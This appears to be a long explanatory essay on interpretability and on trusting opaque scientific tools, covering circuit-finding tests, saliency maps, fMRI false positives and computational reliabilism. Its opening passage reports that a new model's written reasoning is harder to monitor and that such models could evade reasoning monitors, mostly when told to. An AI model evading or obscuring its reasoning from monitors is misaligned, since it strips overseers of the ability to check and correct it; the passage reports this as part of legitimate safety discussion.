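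Models' written reasoning may be becoming a less useful source of information. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed them to. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it still describes keeping the reasoning monitorable as a core research goal.

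Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. These fears are predictions, and the experts did not necessarily blame the technique for Astra's own problems.

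### Models of proteins and DNA

AlphaFold 3 does not write out its reasoning, so researchers have to look inside it or test its predictions to learn how it works. Amodei notes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds are often hard for people to understand and give them no biological insight. He adds that some recent papers have used interpretability to make sense of such patterns.

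Interpretability research could help test whether co-folding models have learned physics. Masters and colleagues could only alter a protein and see where the model put the ligand. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers could look for a feature that is active when a positively charged amino acid is close to a negatively charged part of a ligand. If they found one, they could suppress it and see whether AlphaFold 3 still put ATP in the binding site. If the ATP moved, the model was probably using the charges. If it stayed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might also be detecting the charges in another way. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

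Labelling would be harder than with language, because few people could look at twenty stretches of protein and notice what they have in common, as anyone can with twenty passages about music. Researchers would have to compare each feature with what biologists already know, such as the positions of binding sites. A feature that matches nothing known might be a discovery or an artefact of the autoencoder, and finding out which could take a laboratory experiment.

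### Is a full explanation the right goal?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. A faithful description of what the model did apparently requires an enormous graph, and their short explanations of the Dallas and addition examples leave most of it out. Some researchers conclude that full explanation is the wrong goal. A complete account of a large network might be accurate but too long for anyone to learn much from, like a complete log of a climate simulation. These researchers would rather ask narrow questions, such as whether a model uses a patient's age, and answer each with the simplest method available.

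The difficulty with narrow questions is that someone has to think of them. A researcher studying how a model adds might have tested whether it carries the 1, found that it does not, and still not known how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that broad tools such as attribution graphs are most useful there. They see simpler methods as a complement, useful for testing a hypothesis once someone has one.

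Amodei also aims for less than a full explanation. He compares the goal to a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and in 2025 he expected interpretability to reach it within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A doctor can use a scan without a complete theory of the brain, but she has to know how often it misses a tumour. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their present method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding no problems with it is only weak evidence that a model has none.

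How fully a scientific model can be explained may also depend on whether its subject follows a short rule. Addition modulo 113 does, and the network had learned a version of the rule that fits on a page. Nobody knows whether protein folding follows a comparably short rule. If it doesn't, a network that predicts protein shapes well may have learned thousands of partial regularities, and a full explanation of it would be too long for one person to follow, even if the interpretability tools were perfect.

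## How can an explanation of a complex system be tested?

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. One way to check a method that produces explanations is to try it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods of neuroscience to study a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain, and asked whether the results would have told them how the chip works.

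### A chip studied as a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected. A simulator based on this wiring diagram could show the state of every transistor while the chip ran a game. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games.

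Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

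If damage to a brain region abolished a single skill, a neuroscientist might conclude that the region was responsible for that skill. By the same reasoning, if only Donkey Kong needs certain transistors on the chip to start up, they are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor does a small part of a simple job, such as adding two digits, that any game can use. A transistor might matter to only one game because the other two games did not need that job while starting up.

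The other analyses also gave results that looked like findings about brains:

| Analysis | Result | What the researchers knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to certain brightnesses | The five examples they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
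| Averaging the activity in each region | Different regions have different rhythms, as in a brain | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (a store for results) does not affect the registers (other small stores for numbers) | It does affect them |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Some match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

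The correct explanation, which electrical engineering students learn, is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding the numbers in two registers) and moves on to the next. None of the analyses led to this description, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip, which no neuroscientist has for a brain.

Jonas and Kording could recognize that neuroscience methods gave misleading results about a microprocessor only because they already knew its design. The design served as a test oracle, a known answer against which they could check explanations. But they applied the methods in what they call a naive way, while the chip ran games that mix many operations. They accept that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Their experiment therefore shows that these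 methods can mislead, but not that they always do.

### Is a chip a fair test?

A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects to comparing chips with brains because engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent, so that the same transistors can run any program. They design the transistors without a particular program, such as Donkey Kong, in mind. Learning, by contrast, changes the connections in a brain or a neural network according to how the whole system behaves, so single parts are more likely to correspond to something in the outside world. The post points out that neuroscientists have found brain areas that respond to faces, and that interpretability researchers can steer a network by changing its features.

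Removing one part at a time can mislead, even in a network that has learned its task. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop a small network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. When they removed neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. But when they cut only the connection from neuron 0 to itself, the score fell more than after any other single cut or removal. One possible reason is that this connection restrained neuron 0, which otherwise interfered with the network's play.

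They then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. In effect, they started with every part removed and put the parts back one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of part *i* is the average, over all orders, of

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*),

where *S* is the set of parts already in place and *v* is the network's score. Suppose two neurons can replace each other, so that a network scores 100 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. Removing one at a time makes both look useless. But whichever neuron comes back first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

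Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value in the network, making it the most important by this measure. The value does not show what neuron 0 does, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's connections to find out. Unlike Jonas and Kording, they also had no design to compare their results with.

Tests on real brains can mislead in similar ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one area of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing also disturbs other areas, so its immediate effect exaggerates how much the bird needs the silenced area to sing.

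Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers trained networks to chips for testing neuroscience methods because they are more like brains and researchers can observe and change every part of them. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and may design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. They can test an explanation without a known design by using it to predict the result of a new experiment on the network. This is a good test, but an explanation can pass it and still be wrong about something the experiment did not examine.

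### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can also build a neural network whose program they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler sets the weights without any training, so the network's builders know what every weight is for.

One of their programs calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", it works as follows:

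1. It marks each character with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, it averages the marks up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

In the compiled network, an ordinary layer does the first step and an attention layer does the second. The network keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, one is the mark and one is the answer. A researcher can apply an interpretability method to this network without using the program, then check whether the method finds the mark, the average and the layers that calculate them.

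Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, because every variable has a place of its own. Lindner and colleagues made some of them more realistic by training them to compress their variables into fewer dimensions while still doing the same calculation. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the developers of InterpBench, a later collection of test networks, start from a compiled network and train a new one that carries out the same computation but whose weights are more like those of an ordinary trained network.

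Researchers use such networks to test methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that cause particular behaviours. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the usual test of whether a proposed circuit is faithful. Researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour remains.

Recent results suggest that current methods are unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses a standard task in which a language model completes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". Researchers had already found a circuit for this task, but each combination of method and measure recovered a different, incomplete part of it. Many published circuits also fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

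Some of these failures are clearer than others. The language model in the sentence task learned from text, so its "known" circuit comes from an earlier analysis. If a method misses part of that circuit, either the method or the earlier analysis could be wrong. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

A compiled network leaves no such doubt, but the tasks are easy. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls them relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. There are also few of them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* had 41 cases even after adding new examples to InterpBench, and 16 of those were held back for testing. If a method fails to find a simple program that is known to be there, researchers have good reason to distrust it on a large model. Success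 is weaker evidence, because the method might not work on a network that learned its task through ordinary training.

### Explanations that do not depend on the network

An explanation may have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. Many methods for image classifiers produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the answer. If a network classifies a photograph as a bird, a map that highlights the bird looks convincing, but a program that traced the edges in the photograph would also highlight the bird, without using the network.

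A simple check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and make the map again. The network can then no longer recognize birds, so the map should change if it depended on what the network had learned. If the map looks the same, it was showing something about the photograph.

Some methods have this problem. Hu and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018) on saliency maps and Geirhos and colleagues (2024) on images meant to show what a unit responds to. Both kinds of picture can contain striking patterns that are only weakly connected to the network's computation.

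Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that different explanation methods should give the same explanation, but they warn that all of the methods may agree and be wrong. They therefore also require each method to give consistent explanations in related cases. Several methods that mostly trace edges could meet both requirements by highlighting similar outlines in similar photographs, so researchers still have to change the network and see whether the explanation changes with it.

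An explanation can also describe information that is in the network but that the network does not use. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A researcher could read such a property from the activations and wrongly conclude that the model's answers depend on it. To test for dependence, she has to remove or change the information and see whether the answers change.

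The result of disabling part of a system can be hard to interpret. When researchers disable part of a language model's attention, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A small effect therefore does not prove that the disabled part was unimportant.

### When two explanations pass the same tests

Two different explanations can also fit a network equally well. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. Its first unit outputs 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Its second unit outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if the first unit's output minus the second's is 1.

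One researcher says the network checks whether at least one switch is on, but not both. Another says the two units together count the switches that are on, and the network answers "yes" if the count is 1. Both explanations give the right answer for all four settings of the switches. They also predict what happens if someone replaces the outputs of both units with those from another setting.

A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by forcing the first unit to 0 and the second to 1, a combination that no setting of the switches produces. The count is then 1, so the second explanation predicts "yes". The first explanation predicts "no", because the first unit indicates that no switch is on. The network outputs "no", since 0 − 1 is −1. But the second researcher could object that this experiment put the network in a state that never occurs in use.

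An explanation is identifiable if the evidence supports it and rules out all the others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. In a large network, researchers can try only a small fraction of the possible interventions, so more than one explanation may fit the results.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Both researchers understand the switch network by that standard, because they predict the same answer for every setting.

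Explanations that conflict in their details may still agree at a more general level. Hu and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different sets of features, but that each set covers much the same space of activations. Circuits in models of different sizes can also carry out fairly similar algorithms with different components. A researcher might therefore be justified in claiming that a model uses a certain algorithm, but not that a particular unit is responsible for a step.

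### From the network to nature

Scientists often explain a neural network to learn about what it models, such as a disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that an opaque model can provide this understanding if suitable evidence links it to the phenomenon, an argument Oh and Jin (2026) discuss in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Sullivan compares neural networks to highly idealized scientific models, which can show how something might happen even though they misrepresent parts of the world. Such a "how-possibly" explanation gives a possible cause, whereas a "how-actually" explanation identifies the real one.

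Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough for a how-actually explanation. They describe the reasoning as a chain,

*f* ← *h* ← *g*,

where *f* is the phenomenon, *h* is a model that approximates it, and *g* is an explanation of the model. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes. They measure faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves how nature produces the outcomes, so improving both cannot show that the model works in the same way as nature.

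The two methods of modular addition in the previous section illustrate this. A Clock network and a Pizza network can both add correctly, and researchers can explain both faithfully. A real clock adds hours by rotating its hand, so only the explanation of the Clock network also describes the real clock. Researchers would have to examine the clock to learn this, because correct answers and faithful explanations are possible for both networks.

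### The chest X-ray example

Oh and Jin's main example is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on features unrelated to disease, such as the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

The maps correctly showed that the markers influenced the network's output, which changed far more when the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked them differently. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

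The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lungs, which can be real signs of disease. A doctor would know that a letter on an X-ray is not a sign of COVID-19, because she knows how it got there. But a biologist studying an unfamiliar protein might not know enough to tell a real cause from an accident of data collection.

The example supports a weaker claim than Oh and Jin's, because the networks were not reliable. Tests at other hospitals exposed the problem without any theory of the disease, and the maps showed the researchers what had gone wrong.

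Oh and Jin therefore add a harder case. Suppose a network relies on how patients lie or stand for the X-ray, and the same difference in position separates sick patients from healthy ones at every hospital. The network would pass every test on data from new hospitals, just as a network that recognized the disease would. This case is partly hypothetical. Position was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of DeGrave's datasets, but two datasets cannot show that this is true everywhere.

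Researchers could tell the two networks apart by testing them on an image of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones. If they cannot find such an image, they could add signs of the disease to a healthy patient's image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays, which they cannot learn from the network's record or an explanation of it.

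Scientists could instead build what they know into the network, for example by restricting it to certain causes. Oh and Jin reply that this knowledge also comes from outside the network. Building it in makes an explanation more likely to describe nature, but only as far as the assumptions are correct, and the network may still carry out each permitted step in a way the scientists did not specify.

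Their argument is sound, but it covers only what reliability and faithfulness can establish by themselves. They acknowledge that careful scientists already look for other evidence before claiming to have found a mechanism. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data about atomic nuclei and found that what the networks had learned matched established concepts of nuclear physics surprisingly well. They could check their findings against known physics, as Jonas and Kording could check theirs against the chip's design.

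Hu and colleagues recommend treating a mechanism that matches no known mechanism as a hypothesis and testing it independently of the model where possible. If researchers found that AlphaFold 3 relied on an unfamiliar pattern of amino acids to place a ligand, they could make versions of the protein with and without that pattern and measure how strongly the ligand binds to each.

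## Can a result be trusted when nobody can explain the tool?

According to computational reliabilism, a scientist can be justified in trusting a tool that nobody can explain if she has good evidence that it usually gives correct results. That evidence is often hard to get, and scientists can use a tool for decades before anyone measures how often it is wrong.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism in answer to a sceptical argument:

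1. To be justified in believing a simulation's result, a scientist must be able to check every step that leads to it.
2. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation.
3. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing its results.

They accept the point about human limits but deny that a scientist has to check every step. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Nobody needs to understand the machine to benefit. Likewise, if a scientist believes a result because it came from a reliable simulation, her belief is justified.

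In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out much of what scientists do, so they also require a scientist to be able to give reasons for trusting the methods by which she judged a simulation reliable. She doesn't have to understand the simulation itself. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by placing households at random. If the program's random numbers aren't random, nobody should trust the result, so she needs evidence that they are. That evidence comes from a further test, which may also need checking, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the checking ends.

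Biologists used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how the wave nature of light limits what microscopes can show. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that people can have good reasons to trust a microscope without such a theory. They can inject a cell with fluid and watch what happens, or look at the same structure through microscopes that work on different physical principles. They can also draw a grid, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and check that the microscope shows the grid they drew.

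The grid is a test oracle, because people know what the microscope should show. Scientists have nothing like it for many simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore suggest four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with observations.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists check whether models with different structures give the same result.
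- **Past successes and failures.** The methods used to build the simulation may have worked well, or badly, in earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation relatively strong evidence because they rest on mathematics, but they consider expert knowledge weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They offer no way to measure how strong each kind of evidence is.

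They also concede that expert knowledge matters more than validation in climate science because observations are so scarce. This is a problem because experts tend to look hardest for errors when a result surprises them. The climate model CESM2 stood out because its climate sensitivity was unusually high. If its errors had produced an ordinary value, its modellers would have had less reason to look for them.

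### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Past success is good evidence only if someone has checked that the earlier results were correct. For many years, functional MRI researchers did not check this for their most common statistical methods.

Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use to find the parts of the brain that become more active during a task. The software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels and accepts a 5% risk of error for each, about 5,000 will seem active by chance. Many researchers therefore look for clusters of active voxels:

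1. The software keeps only voxels that pass a first threshold, such as *p* = 0.01. Chance alone would carry one voxel in a hundred past it.
2. It joins neighbouring voxels into clusters.
3. It calculates how large a cluster must be for chance to produce one of that size, anywhere in the brain, in only 5% of studies. It reports only clusters at least that large.

The cluster-size calculation depends on how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in others. If noise in distant voxels is more alike than the software assumes, large clusters will occur by chance more often than calculated.

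*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the three leading packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. The researchers invented the timing of a task and analysed the scans as if people had been doing it. They ran 3 million analyses with different packages and settings, drawing groups of people at random and looking for activity linked to the imaginary task or for differences between two groups. There should have been nothing to find, so only about 5% of the analyses should have reported a cluster.

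With a first threshold of 0.01, false-positive rates reached about 70%. With a threshold of 0.001, they were much closer to 5% but still nearly always above it. When the packages tested each voxel individually and corrected for the number of tests, the rate was 5% or lower.

The packages relied on two false assumptions about noise. They assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, when in real scans it extends further, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. Eklund and colleagues also tried a permutation test, which needs neither assumption. It repeatedly shuffles which people belong to which group and records the largest cluster each time, to estimate from the scans how large a cluster can arise by chance. This gave the right error rate whenever they compared two groups, but not always when they tested one group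 alone.

They also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's program for calculating cluster sizes, which made results look more significant than they were. AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, while the study was under way. In a commentary published by Stanford's reproducibility centre, a researcher described a growing number of papers that used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis and then switched to AFNI for this one step. The commentary suggests that the program attracted researchers because it gave "better results", so the bug may have helped make it popular.

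### The correction and the replies

The paper originally said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, a rough count of every functional MRI study ever published. Discover's *Cluster Failure* reports that Eklund and colleagues had published similar findings years earlier, but that this number helped produce headlines casting doubt on all functional MRI. Eklund and colleagues asked the journal to correct it, and the journal at first declined because the change concerned interpretation, not fact. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to the interpretation of weakly significant results.

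Nichols made a better estimate in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, and 59% of those corrected for testing many voxels. Of the papers that made this correction, 79% used clusters, and 24% of these used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols stressed that the inputs were rough and that not all of these papers were wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. By the same estimates, about 13,000 papers with original data had made no correction, which may be a bigger problem than the faulty software.

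The choice of threshold was closely linked to the choice of package. In the 480 studies behind the last percentage, 53 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Many researchers presumably accepted their package's suggested setting.

Cox, Chen and colleagues replied for AFNI's developers in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that critics had greatly exaggerated the effect of the bug. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), they called the paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because the paper concentrated on the highest error rates. This is a fair criticism of the 70% figure, since Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* shows rates for one set of data of 20 to 40% with lenient settings and 10 to 20% with stricter ones. But Cox told Alzforum that the finding "does call into question weak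 results", and his team added a more realistic model of noise and a permutation test to AFNI.

In defense of SPM, Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known this, but thousands of papers had used such a threshold.

Other critics blamed the design of the test. The imaginary task had the same timing for everyone, so the software might have detected something that people in a scanner really do at the same moment. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) repeated the analyses with two imaginary tasks and a different random timing for each person, and the error rates did not fall.

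However, they found that the resting scans were not a perfect test oracle. Noise apparently caused by breathing and heartbeat was similar from person to person, especially in the scans from Oulu in Finland, which explained why the permutation test had sometimes failed on single groups. When they removed the noise and tested for both increases and decreases in activity, the permutation test gave the right rate, but FSL's standard method still did not.

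The case also shows a weakness in the definition of computational reliabilism, which refers to "a reliable computer simulation" as if a tool were simply reliable or not. SPM was fairly reliable with one threshold and unreliable with another. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because how reliable a process seems depends on how broadly one describes it. A scientist therefore needs evidence of how reliable the tool is with her settings and on data like hers.

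### Do independent programs fail independently?

Durán and Formanek argue that if enough different models agree on a result, it is very likely true of the real world. One of their examples compares two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5 to 10% in how many people it would infect. This is some evidence that the predicted timing doesn't depend on how a modeller represents the population. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and an error in those could have made both wrong.

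The brain-imaging packages had the same weakness. Separate teams developed SPM, FSL and AFNI, but all three relied on the assumption that noise follows a Gaussian curve. A researcher who found the same false cluster with all three would have become more confident for no good reason.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never communicate. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version. Individually, the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if failures were independent.

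A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both have a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, so the actual rate is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

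The programmers in the experiment were students with similar training, so professional teams with different backgrounds might do better. Agreement between programs is still useful evidence, but multiplying the programs' failure rates does not measure how strong that evidence is.

### Conditions for using an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder apply a version of computational reliabilism to images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope's data have large gaps, which researchers fill using imaging algorithms. They cannot keep up with the data. Their images of the black hole M87* from observations in 2017, 2018 and 2021 appeared in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Machine learning could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder would accept an opaque method if it met these conditions:

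- Its training data are varied enough to cover the physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They first test it in conditions that they have already studied by other means.
- If they use it in new conditions, its results agree with those of independent methods.

Researchers could meet the first three by using machine learning to monitor M87* at the resolution they already have. In that case, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for anyone to explain how the method works.

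Doboszewski and Elder base these conditions partly on a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Asteroids that cross the telescope's view leave curved trails. In the first year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network then found 2,487 more possible trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Doboszewski and Elder call the network's reliability well founded. But almost a third of its finds did not pass the scientists' checks. Much of the trust in the final list therefore comes from those checks, not the network.

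### When conditions change

A tool's good record is weak evidence that it will work under new conditions. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a history of success in one field may be unreliable in another. It may not be obvious that the conditions have changed. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned to estimate, from one simulated galaxy, how much matter a simulated universe contained. It was accurate to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations of the same kind of universe, and nobody could easily tell why because the network was opaque. Real galaxies may differ from those in both sets of simulations.

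PRIMO, a machine-learning method for black hole images, raises the same problem. Its developers trained it on 30,720 images from simulations of gas around a black hole. It learned how coarse and fine details usually go together, and used this to make an image of M87* from the same data as the original 2019 image, but about twice as sharp. Doboszewski and Elder would not trust details finer than the telescope can resolve, because researchers have nothing independent to compare them with. The condition of agreement with independent methods is also hard to meet, because PRIMO's simulations used a mass estimate for the black hole that came partly from the 2019 image. Agreement with that image is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

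Independent agreement is therefore hardest to get where scientists most want to use a powerful new method. They can check its result against another method if they already have one that works in the new conditions. Otherwise, the new method's good record elsewhere is a reason to investigate the result but not to accept it.

### Reliable for what purpose?

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks how much control scientists keep when they use such tools. He says they have epistemic control over a tool to the extent that it meets two conditions. "Tracking" means they can establish whether what the tool does fits the standards of their field. "Tracing" means at least one of them can follow how it reached its result, in terms the field accepts. A network that detects cancer from a stray mark on a scan would fail the tracking condition, even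 if it were usually right.

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic in fearing that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. People still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and opacity matters more for some goals than for others. For example, a model that sorts tumours into types can be useful even if nobody can explain it, because biologists can compare its types with clinical and laboratory measurements. To learn how a cancer develops, they need a model whose parts correspond to genes, proteins or processes, and the parts of a large neural network usually do not.

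So far this agrees with computational reliabilism. But Ratti adds that a tool influences what scientists try to achieve. If machine learning is good at classifying tumours but bad at explaining them, biologists may drift towards classification without deciding to. A record of correct classifications would not reveal this shift, because it measures success only at the task the tool can do.

Reliability also depends on which errors matter. Suppose 1,000 tissue samples include 100 tumours. One model finds 90 of the tumours and raises 90 false alarms. A second finds only 60 but raises no false alarms. The second model classifies 96% of the samples correctly, compared with 90% for the first, but it misses 40 tumours instead of 10. A scientist who compared only overall accuracy would choose the second model, which a doctor might refuse to use because it misses so many tumours.

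### Should scientists use models they can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it always matched the original, it could replace it. If it gives the same answer 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and even where they agree it may reach the answer differently.

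She also denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program with secret workings that courts use to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma is dangerous for these patients, but fewer of them had died because hospitals had treated them so intensively. A doctor who relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar mistakes it had learned. The network would still have done well on past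 records, because those records contained the same pattern.

Doboszewski and Elder agree that courts should prefer interpretable models, because a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision. They think astronomers can be less strict about this, since a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. They also point out that building an accurate interpretable model takes a lot of expert work. Whether interpretable models are also less accurate depends on the field. One group of physicists expects a trade-off in the analysis of particle collisions, while another group found that interpretable models could catalogue star clusters about as well as existing methods.

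Rudin's advice is persuasive where someone has built an interpretable model that performs as well as an opaque one, or where trying to build one is worth the effort. It helps less with problems such as predicting protein shapes, for which nobody has an interpretable model of comparable accuracy. The safety of an interpretable model also depends on whether its readers know enough to recognize an absurd rule.

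### Checking the answer instead of the tool

Sometimes a scientist can ignore the tool and check its answer. If a program nobody understands factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The check can also be incomplete. The scientists who looked at the 2,487 possible asteroid trails could reject false ones, but the list did not show which trails the network had missed.

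In mathematics, the answer can include a proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible.
2. Show that such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list.
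3. For each arrangement on the list, show that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original. The original map then did not need five colours after all, which is a contradiction.

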